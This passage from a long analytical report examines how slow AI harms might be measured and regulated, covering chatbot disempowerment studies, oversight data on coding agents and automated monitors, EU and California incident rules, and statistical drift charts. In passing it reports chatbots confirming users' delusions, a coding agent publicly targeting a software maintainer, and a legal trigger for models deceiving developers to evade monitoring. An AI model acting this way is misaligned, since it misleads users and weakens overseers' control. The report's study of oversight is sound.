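The design is also weak at detecting slow harms, because the comparison group disappears once the last team gets the tool. If skill takes five years to fade and the rollout takes one, the researchers will see only the beginning of the decline. An employer could keep a few teams off the tool for longer, but that may be hard to justify if the tool saves lives. Researchers could also continue extra training for a randomly chosen group after the rollout, and compare teams that kept practising with teams that did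 not.

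## Usage data and surveys on trust, information quality and human control

To show that something is eroding, researchers have to measure it at least twice, in the same way and among comparable people. Some of the best-known figures on AI use come from a single measurement. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares amount to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

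One estimate can't show whether the problem is growing, because the shares might have been twice as high or half as high a year earlier. The number of users in crisis would also rise with ChatGPT's popularity even if the chatbot harmed no one, because some people in any large population are in crisis every week. To find out whether the chatbot is doing harm, OpenAI would have to repeat the estimate with the same definitions and compare its users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

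### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined how common situational disempowerment was in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and whether that was changing over time. Both lead researchers worked at Anthropic. The paper defines a person as situationally disempowered if her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Losing a skill doesn't count unless she needed it to form accurate beliefs, make her own value judgements or act on her values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

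The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user values, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, act as the judge of right and wrong, or make personal decisions for the user. A Claude model rated 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on a four-level scale from none to severe. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software.

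Evidence of actual disempowerment was rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Both figures are probably too low, since a person who regrets taking advice may never come back to say so.

The 0.076% figure is also less certain than it looks. When the researchers compared the model's ratings with people's, over 95% were within one level, but a model could pass that test and still often confuse moderate cases with severe ones. If it wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Measuring something this rare would require a much stricter check, and Sharma and his colleagues warn readers not to treat the rates as precise.

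Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time, so the researchers measured the trend using rated interactions, which it keeps for longer. They used more than 500,000 that users had given a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Signs of actual disempowerment also rose in the summer but fell at the end of the period.

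The researchers applied the same definitions and the same model to every month, so a widening idea of what counts as harm can't explain the rise. They also found that people had started to discuss riskier subjects, but the rates rose within those subjects too.

A change in who gives feedback is harder to rule out. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, 300 of them because Claude failed at a task. If 35 of the other 700 are potentially disempowering, the rate is 3.5% of all rated conversations. If a better model then cuts the ratings about failures to 100 and nothing else changes, the rate rises to 4.4% (35 of 800). Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. The increase began around when Anthropic released two new models, but it continued over several months, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the releases alone explain it.

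Users were more likely than average to give a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential, including those where they had apparently adopted a false belief. They disapproved mainly when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. A company that waited for complaints would therefore hear about the cases users regretted but miss many of the false beliefs.

### The trajectory neglect thesis

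Because of privacy restrictions, Sharma's team rated each conversation separately and couldn't follow a user across conversations. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (October 2026) argue that some harms appear only over a series of conversations. They describe a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible, and a reviewer who read it alone would approve it. But over many sessions, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and make other explanations harder to consider.

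The tendency to underestimate slow-building harms, called trajectory neglect, has been attributed to a focus on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. These harms are harder to see, since a dangerous answer can be copied and inspected but a gradual loss of confidence leaves no such record. Their causes are also hard to separate. If a user becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or loneliness may have led her to use it, or both. Before researchers can measure a change in a person's life, they also have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period.

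Social media research supports the idea that feedback changes what people do next. Li and colleagues cite Brady and colleagues, who found that people expressed more moral outrage online after others rewarded them for it. They also cite Beyens and colleagues, who found that social media use was associated with better moods in some adolescents, worse moods in others and little difference in the rest. A study that reported only the average could have missed the adolescents who felt worse.

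The idea that chatbots work the same way is still a hypothesis. Li and colleagues think the feedback may be tighter with chatbots, because a chatbot can write a new argument in answer to a user's latest objection, while a feed mostly chooses among existing posts. But they warn that repeated use is not in itself harmful. People also learn through repetition, and some feel less lonely after using AI companions. Researchers therefore have to specify an adverse outcome and show that AI use contributed to it.

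The experiments so far are short. Li and colleagues report that Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of using a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found no significant effects on the outcomes they measured. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

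Following people for longer would help, but it would require keeping their most private conversations. Li and colleagues warn that research tracking people over time must not become an excuse for unlimited surveillance, and they ask for consent and limits on how long data is kept. A panel of volunteers who agreed to regular interviews and to share their logs would meet these conditions, though such volunteers may not be typical users.

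### How often people let coding agents act without approval

There are more repeated measurements of human control, mostly from Claude Code, an Anthropic program in which Claude writes and runs software for a user. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's supervision varied with experience and over time. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

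| Measure | From | To | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude needed no approval | About 20% | Over 40% | New users and users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% | Users with about 10 sessions and more experienced users |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Interventions per session by Anthropic's staff | 5.4 | 3.3 | August and December 2025 |

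Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance but interrupt more often. Anthropic thinks they watch the work and intervene when necessary instead of checking every step. The Decoder, however, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate nearly doubled, but only to 9% of turns.

Interruptions are also a poor measure of vigilance. Anthropic found that users interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help in 7%. A rise in interruptions could therefore mean that users are more alert, more impatient or working on harder problems.

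The first two rows of the table compare users by experience, so they don't show that people in general supervised less over time. The auto-approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the program more from the start, while more cautious people used it less or gave it up. Anthropic could check this by following the same users from their first session to their 750th.

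The last two rows do compare dates. The longest turns nearly doubled in three months, then shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. As with the trophy fish in Key West, the typical value could hide a change among the extremes. Anthropic's staff intervened less often as Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they may have been responding sensibly to a better tool. Anthropic calls the gap between what its models can do alone and what users let them do a "deployment overhang", so it treats the growth in autonomy partly as customers taking up unused capacity.

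### When people approve almost everything

By August, Anthropic had become more sceptical of human approval. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A careful reviewer would also approve most requests, because most commands are safe. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely.

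An experiment tested their attention directly by showing 1,053 paid testers, partway through a coding task, a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, and the share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than ordinary users. But the decline, which happened within a single session, is what we would expect if people get used to clicking "yes".

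By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had also written a standing rule that let Claude run certain commands without asking. This share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, the clearest upward trend in the oversight data. Writing such a rule once removes a check from every later session.

In February, Anthropic said that users with 750 sessions let Claude work without approval in over 40% of their sessions. In August, it said that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. The two figures cover different groups of users and Anthropic measured them in different ways, so the lower August figure doesn't show that control is returning to humans.

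On 14 August Anthropic began making an automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A graph of human approvals would therefore drop in August because of a company decision that anyone can date and question, rather than because users had slowly become careless. Safety may even have improved, since the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic published that figure to support its own product change, so an independent test would be useful.

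If this check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who by then may have had little practice at judging such requests. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* raises the same worry as Gan and Gan about human oversight in general, but it is an opinion piece and does not measure skill loss over time. Anthropic could measure this by repeating its experiment every year with experienced users.

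### From under 1% to 26% in six months

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company rated its work on a scale designed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Claude "leads" work rated AL4, meaning it can do most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. It had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, Claude does large parts of the work under close direction.

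"Gradual" is a poor description of such a fast change. A year-on-year rule like the one for the radiologists would have no trouble detecting a rise of 25 percentage points. But part of the suddenness may come from the way Anthropic counts. As with the frozen lake, a steady change can look abrupt when people record only whether it has crossed a line. Suppose Claude's independence varies from task to task along a bell curve, and the whole curve moves up by the same amount each month. If 1% of tasks were above the AL4 line in February, the monthly figures to August could be

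1%, 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 18%, 26%

The underlying change is steady, but the share rises by six points in the first three months and by 19 in the next three. A rule that required a review after a rise of more than ten points in a quarter would not trigger one until the summer. Anthropic could show the early movement by publishing the share of work at every level each month, because tasks would move up through the lower levels before many of them reached AL4.

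The measurement is also new. Anthropic based it on internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. If the rating model overstated AI's role in both months, the level would be wrong but the increase might still be real. A change in how staff recorded their work could distort the increase too.

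Having Claude lead more work could become harmful if people lose the ability to check it. Mint reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it was taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a human.

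People therefore saw about one case for every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Those 50 cases may be the only ones that needed a person, or as many as the reviewers had time for. If the number of agents doubled and reviewers still saw 50 cases a week, the share that people checked would halve without anyone deciding to check less. In one sign that review is already strained, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at the company. If Anthropic published every month how many transcripts were flagged and how many of those a person read, outsiders could see whether review was keeping up.

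### AI-written articles, Wikipedia's readers and trust in news

Information quality is harder to track because no single company's logs cover it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists the data infrastructure for tracking AI's effects among the systems struggling to keep up with the technology.

In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite ran a sample of online articles through software that detects AI-written text. The share classed as AI-written rose quickly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, then levelled off at about half during 2024. The plateau might be real, or the software might have missed more of the text written by newer models. The data also count articles rather than readers, and an AI-written article may be accurate. They show a large change in how online articles are written, but detecting a fall in quality would require a separate measurement, such as the number of errors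 in articles on a fixed sample of topics each year.

Wikipedia depends on volunteer editors, many of whom start as readers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reported that human page views over recent months were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall partly to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's content. The foundation found the decline only after better bot detection showed that much of an apparent surge in human visits had come from bots. Page views are at best an early sign of harm, because if fewer readers eventually meant fewer editors, the articles might not get noticeably worse for years. The foundation would also have to track the number of active editors and how quickly they correct errors.

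The best-known repeated survey of trust in news provides little evidence that AI is steadily eroding it. The Reuters Institute asks people in dozens of countries whether they trust most news most of the time. Across all the countries, 44% did in 2021, 42% in 2022, and 40% in each of the next three years. Trust had stopped falling by early 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release, and stayed flat while AI-written text spread. The average can hide falls in some countries, but it shows no general collapse.

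Even a clear trend in trust would be hard to judge, because trust is only useful when it is deserved. If news became less reliable but people trusted it as much as before, the survey would show no change even though the public was worse off. Measured trust might also fall for a good reason, such as people learning to doubt fabricated stories. A better survey would give people a mix of true and false reports every year and record how well they told them apart.

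### Who can see the data

Most of the evidence on disempowerment and human control comes from Anthropic's research on its own products. The company deserves some credit for publishing unflattering figures, but it also chooses what to measure and when to stop measuring it. Claude's users may differ from other AI users, so a trend in Anthropic's data may not appear elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues published their definitions and rating instructions, which would let other developers make comparable measurements.

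Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own employees'. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company also intends to keep publishing its new measurements. The evaluators could keep a fixed set of old, anonymised conversations and rate it again whenever the rating method changed, to learn how much of any rise in these series came from the new method.

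Developers also have the best means of separating cause from coincidence, because they often release a feature to some users before others. If they chose those users at random and followed both groups for a year, they could learn, for example, whether a chatbot that remembers past conversations makes people more dependent on it. Researchers outside the company can see dependence rise as memory features spread, but they can't choose who gets the feature first.

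## How current AI incident rules treat harms without an event

A developer that finds a harmful trend in its own usage data may have no legal duty to report it. Laws on AI incidents mostly require a report after a particular event, and a gradual loss of trust or skill rarely involves one. Some provisions cover more than such events, so whether a developer must report depends on the exact wording.

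### What counts as a serious incident in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medicine. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, their providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

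- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the start date as 2 August 2026. But according to the National Law Review, amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so Article 73 may have little to apply to before then.

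The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early-warning system that will help authorities spot harmful patterns. It also limits them to serious incidents, because authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. But authorities can't find a pattern in small harms if nobody reports them.

Skill loss fits the definition badly. Suppose an out-of-practice radiologist misses a tumour while the software is down. The case might qualify, because the draft guidance lists temporary downtime among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, and she might have seen the tumour with the software running. But the report would describe one outage and one patient, years after her skill began to fade. It probably wouldn't reach the AI regulator anyway, because Article 73 limits reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental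 rights. Harm to health falls under separate medical device rules, which define an incident to include a device that deteriorates and "any undesirable side-effect", but a regulator would have to stretch that phrase to include a doctor's lost skill.

The guidance provides a fixed baseline for the software but not for the people who use it. A system malfunctions if its performance falls below the level stated in the provider's technical documentation, so a slow decline in accuracy would eventually qualify if it also led to one of the four outcomes.

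Small harms can most easily add up in the fundamental rights category, which the guidance would restrict to infringements that significantly affect rights on a large scale. Its examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds. A regulator might never look into a single refused loan, but would look into thousands. However, the category applies only when someone has broken the law, so it would not cover a general decline in trust in news, which is not illegal.

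The Act also mentions widespread infringements, which harm people's collective interests in several member states. The guidance includes public health and the functioning of democratic institutions among these interests, and slow-building harms can damage both. But a widespread infringement must be unlawful, and under the guidance it must also qualify as a serious incident. The OECD defines an AI incident more broadly, to include a "circumstance or series of events".

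Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate duty to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the details. Signatories must give an incident's start and end dates, or their best approximations. They must also report related patterns, including data on near misses, but only as part of a report on a serious incident. They may cover several similar serious incidents in one report, but this provision doesn't allow several minor incidents to add up to a serious one.

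### California's single incident

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first law in the United States on the safety of frontier AI. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full text, gives four kinds:

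1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

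A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

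Suppose a chatbot contributes to 60 deaths in a year by encouraging delusions, one user at a time. The total exceeds 50, but the deaths are 60 separate incidents rather than one, and none involves the listed conduct. The developer would have nothing to report unless someone could show that it had lost control of the model.

SB 53 also requires some work on a fixed schedule. From January 2027, for example, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It doesn't have to review the definition of "critical safety incident", so that definition could continue to cover the wrong harms.

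### Ten cases and eight criteria

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such rules would detect the incidents they are meant to catch. The researchers built a framework from eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as finance and public health. They then applied it to ten cases, checking whether it would have raised an alarm, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied the details of each case to see when the result would change.

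The criteria form a flowchart. Assessors first ask whether AI contributed to the incident and whether it falls within the framework's scope. They immediately escalate a few dangers, such as theft of a model's weights, even if nobody has been hurt. Otherwise, they look for earlier incidents with the same root cause and assess them as a cluster. They rate the type and severity of the harm, then consider whether it crosses borders and whether it is irreversible. Finally, they ask whether a near miss has revealed a weakness that could cause harm elsewhere.

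| Outcome | Meaning | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | Needs international coordination | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | Information sharing or support is enough | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
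| Discard | Needs no international response | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later committed a school shooting |

None of the three discarded cases was a slow harm. Assessors couldn't confirm that AI had played a part in the ricin plot, and another case involved military systems, which were out of scope. In the shooting, AI had offered a chance to give a warning, which was missed, but had not been a cause.

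The framework worked well for sudden, severe incidents with a clear chain of causes. It caught the deepfakes and the psychological harm only because it allowed related cases to be grouped together. Users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at the peak, but a single image would score only 2 or 3 on a five-level severity scale. For any one conversation, it was impossible to tell whether the psychological harm would have happened without the AI.

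Even with clustering, the written severity scale didn't clearly justify these two results. A case must reach Level 4 to be escalated for severity, but Gomez and colleagues report that neither case reached that level in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. The assessors must therefore have relied partly on their own judgement that the harm was severe, and other assessors might have decided differently.

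The exercise also tested the researchers' own framework rather than the laws. They reached their conclusions about the AI Act and SB 53 by comparing the legal texts, as of April 2026, with what the ten cases had shown to be necessary. A more direct test would ask several lawyers which of the same cases a developer would have had to report under each law.

### Four gaps in the laws

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that lead to missed harms. The first is that most triggers require confirmed harm, even for dangers that need a response before anyone is hurt. They contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox at once.

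They slightly misstate the gap in California. They say a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death, bodily injury or property damage, but that wording comes from the chapter that protects whistleblowers. The definition that governs developers' reports leaves out property damage, so the gap is wider than they suggest. The gap is narrower in Europe for companies that have signed the code of practice, which requires them to report a theft of weights within five days even if it causes no further harm.

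Triggers that don't require harm wouldn't help much with slow-building harms, because they still require an event, such as a theft or a deception. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post about a proposed federal bill called the FRONTIER Act, says that three of the bill's four triggers require no harm, but concludes that the government could "still only act on large events". TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a European event with no demonstrated harm. It points out that nothing was stolen, and that misbehaviour with no concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. Slow-building harms have the reverse problem, since the harm is real but there is no event from which to count a deadline.

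The second gap is that the laws assess incidents one at a time. Gomez and colleagues base this claim partly on SB 53's phrase "a single incident", which appears only in the definition of catastrophic risk. The phrase doesn't limit the parts of the law on stolen weights and loss of control, under which one injured person is enough. But their conclusion about California holds because no part of the law allows small harms to be added together. The same conclusion is too strong for the EU if the Commission keeps its draft examples of large-scale discrimination.

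The third gap is that developers can't test some thresholds, and others are very high. To apply the AI Act's category on fundamental rights, a developer would have to work out which laws protect those rights, what would breach each law, and how a breach would show up in its data. California's figures are easier to apply but exclude many harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but stays below the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds.

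They prefer the approach of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures at financial firms. It sets several measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption lasting more than 24 hours.

### A trigger that is always met

The fourth gap is the most relevant to slow-building harms, and it also affects Gomez and colleagues' framework. Its questions are written as if every incident begins, spreads and ends. If a small share of chatbot users around the world are in distress every week, the answer to "Has this crossed a border?" is always yes. A regulator who escalated the problem every week would soon be ignored, but if she didn't escalate it because nothing had changed, a harm affecting hundreds of thousands of people would go unnoticed.

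Clustering incidents doesn't solve this, although it helps with repeated failures. DORA requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause. If a faulty update causes ten outages at a bank, each affecting 15,000 different clients, no single outage reaches a limit of 100,000 clients, but together they affect 150,000.

A rule that combines only incidents within a set period, as Gomez and colleagues' framework does, may still miss a slow harm. Earlier harm drops out of the calculation, as it does with a rolling baseline. If a fault harms 2,000 new people a month, a six-month window never includes more than 12,000 of them, even though the total reaches 100,000 after 50 months.

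### Tolerances borrowed from finance

Banks have long dealt with continuing harms such as fraud. Because they cannot eliminate fraud, they compare their losses with a baseline and escalate if losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England also requires firms to set impact tolerances, which define the point at which disruption to an important service becomes intolerable.

Gomez and colleagues want AI regulators to adopt this approach for standing conditions. The trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, rather than its presence. Watching the distribution can reveal changes that don't show up in an average. Suppose a tenth of a chatbot's users are teenagers and 0.10% of all users show signs of a harm. If the rate rises to 0.28% among teenagers and falls to 0.08% among adults, the overall rate is still 0.10%.

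The paper proposes three steps in a fixed order. The first is to agree on categories of harm, because companies' figures can't be compared or added up if each company measures something different. These categories are easy to mix up. The paper itself describes OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% of weekly users as including suicidal ideation, which OpenAI had counted separately.

The second step is continuous monitoring, but companies have published only occasional research findings. Developers own most of the necessary data and have the least incentive to report bad news. Gomez and colleagues therefore argue that reporting should be mandatory, and expect that regulators will need to pool data from several developers to get a reliable baseline.

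The last step is to set the limits that trigger a report. A company would have to report a spike above the baseline, a sustained increase over a set period, or a rate that crossed a threshold for a particular harm. If regulators set these limits before completing the earlier steps, each developer would in effect choose its own baseline.

### A slow rise and a harm that stays high

Whether this remedy catches a slow-building harm depends on the baseline. Suppose 0.10% of users show signs of a harm, and the share grows by 1.5% a month. A rule with a 20% tolerance would never trigger a report if it compared the rate with its level a year earlier, just as the year-on-year rule missed the radiologists' decline. If the rule used the starting rate as a fixed baseline, it would trigger a report in the thirteenth month.

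A fixed baseline doesn't help if the harm was already too common when monitoring began. Regulators are likely to start counting only after hundreds of millions of people are using a product, so the first figure will include any harm the product is already doing. If the rate then stays at 0.10%, no trigger based on a change in the rate will fire, even if the number of users doubles from 400 million to 800 million and the number of people affected doubles from 400,000 to 800,000.

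Gomez and colleagues treat fraud monitoring and impact tolerances as examples of the same method, but the two work differently. A fraud baseline describes the usual level, while an impact tolerance sets a limit based on what people can bear, regardless of past levels. Their third reporting condition, a threshold for a particular harm, could work like an impact tolerance and apply to the present level of harm as well as to changes in it. To set such a threshold, a regulator would have to decide how much distress is acceptable, which monitoring cannot determine. Companies might also aim to stay just below the threshold.

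If a harm is above the limit from the first day, the regulator again has a trigger that is always met. The regulator could make the first breach start a different duty. The company might have to publish a plan to lower the rate, with yearly targets, and a new alarm would go off only if it missed one. Fisheries managers already do something similar when they put a depleted stock on a rebuilding plan.

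### The case for event-based rules

A company and its regulator can usually agree on when a death or a break-in happened, so both can tell whether a report is late. California can then seek up to $1 million for each violation. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the maximum EU fine for failing to report as €15 million or 3% of turnover. It would be harder to punish a company for failing to notice that the rate of a harm had become abnormal.

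Event-based rules also create little work for a company with no incidents, whereas measuring an ongoing condition means analysing large numbers of private conversations for as long as the product is in use. The Commission also has good reason to limit what companies must report. If OpenAI had to file a separate report for each of the roughly 560,000 users a week who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, regulators would receive about 29 million reports a year.

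A report of a specific event is also often more useful for fixing a problem than a report of a gradual trend. Investigators can work out how an attacker got in and close that route, but a rise in distress among users could have many causes inside and outside the product.

According to DLA Piper (2025), the AI Act leaves many of the terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or vague, and companies have complained that this makes it hard to design a reporting system. But vague terms are easier to fix than a missing category. Regulators could keep the incident reports and also require a short table of agreed prevalence figures every quarter. This requirement would be nearly as easy to enforce as incident reporting, because anyone could check whether the table had arrived, even if they disagreed about what the figures meant.

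## Statistical charts that detect slow drift

If regulators received a table of harm rates every quarter, they would have to decide which changes mattered. Much of the change from one quarter to the next is chance. A slow drift can stay smaller than this random variation for years, so anyone who judges each figure on its own is likely to miss it. Industrial statisticians developed two charts that detect such drift by combining many small deviations. E. S. Page introduced CUSUM (cumulative sum) in 1954, and S. W. Roberts introduced EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) in 1959.

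### Two ways to combine small deviations

Suppose a hospital tests its radiologists without software every quarter. Their average score starts at 90 and varies by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, so about two-thirds of the quarterly averages fall between 86 and 94. The simplest chart signals when an average is more than three standard deviations from the baseline, which for this hospital means a score below 78.

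CUSUM keeps a running total of shortfalls instead. If *x*(*t*) is the score in quarter *t*, measured in standard deviations, the total is

*C*(*t*) = max[0, *C*(*t* − 1) + baseline − *x*(*t*) − *k*]

Each quarter, the hospital works out how far the score fell short of the baseline, subtracts an allowance *k* and adds the result to the running total. The allowance keeps small random shortfalls from accumulating. The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit *h*. A good quarter lowers the total, but never below zero, so years of excellent scores can't offset a later decline.

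In the university course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that the best value of *k* is half the size of the change one wants to detect, because it gives the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. A common default is 0.5, which suits a change of one standard deviation.

EWMA averages the scores, giving the most weight to the latest:

*z*(*t*) = *λx*(*t*) + (1 − *λ*)*z*(*t* − 1)

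The average starts at the baseline. If *λ* is 0.1, the newest score gets 10% of the weight, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. Averaging cancels out much of the random variation, so the limits can be far narrower than three standard deviations. In units of one standard deviation, they are

baseline ± *L*√{[*λ*/(2 − *λ*)] × [1 − (1 − *λ*)²ᵗ]}

With *λ* = 0.1 and *L* = 2.814, the limits soon settle at 0.646 standard deviations on either side of the baseline.

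### A fall of 0.2 points a quarter

In this example, the radiologists' score falls by 0.2 points, or 0.05 standard deviations, a quarter. The example leaves out random variation for now. The CUSUM has *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5.

| Quarter | Score | Shortfall (standard deviations) | CUSUM (limit 5) | EWMA shortfall (limit 0.646) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.207 |
| 15 | 87.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.393 |
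| 20 | 86.0 | 1.00 | 2.75 | 0.605 |
| 21 | 85.8 | 1.05 | 3.30 | 0.649 (alarm) |
| 24 | 85.2 | 1.20 | 5.25 (alarm) | 0.786 |

For the first ten quarters, the shortfall is no larger than the allowance, so the CUSUM stays at zero. After that, the CUSUM grows faster every quarter because each shortfall is larger than the last. The EWMA signals in the 21st quarter and the CUSUM in the 24th. The three-standard-deviation rule doesn't signal until the 61st, more than fifteen years after the decline began.

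That comparison somewhat understates how quickly the simple rule signals, because it ignores random variation in the scores. As the average sinks, a quarter's score becomes more likely to fall below 78 by chance. With normal random variation, the simple rule has an even chance of signalling by the 31st quarter. The drift charts' lead is therefore smaller in practice than the table suggests, but it grows when the decline is slower. With no random variation and a decline of only 0.01 standard deviations a quarter, the EWMA would signal in the 74th quarter, the CUSUM in the 82nd and the simple rule in the 301st.

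### Average run length

A chart that detects drift early is of little use if it also gives constant false alarms. Statisticians measure both detection speed and false alarms by the average run length, which is the average number of observations before a chart signals. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. According to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the software company SigmaXL, the three-standard-deviation rule gives a false alarm once every 370.4 observations on average. The table adds standard published values for the two drift charts, each set to detect changes in both directions.

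| Chart | Average run length with no change | After a sudden change of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Three-standard-deviation rule | 370 | 44 |
| CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | 465 | 10 |
| EWMA (*λ* = 0.1, *L* = 2.814) | 500 | 10 |

The drift charts are therefore better on both counts for a change of this size. The simple rule is quicker only for large jumps, so many organisations run it alongside a drift chart. In another example, SigmaXL sets an EWMA chart with *λ* = 0.05 to give false alarms exactly as rarely as the simple rule. This chart signals a change of one standard deviation after about seven observations on average. That figure applies to a change present from the start, because the chart's limits begin narrow and then widen.

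Run lengths vary widely, so the average can mislead. SigmaXL simulated a CUSUM with an average run length of 370 observations and found that half the false alarms came within 255. At one observation a quarter, 370 observations take more than 92 years, so a regulator with quarterly data could accept more frequent false alarms in return for a quicker response.

### When the baseline moves with the score

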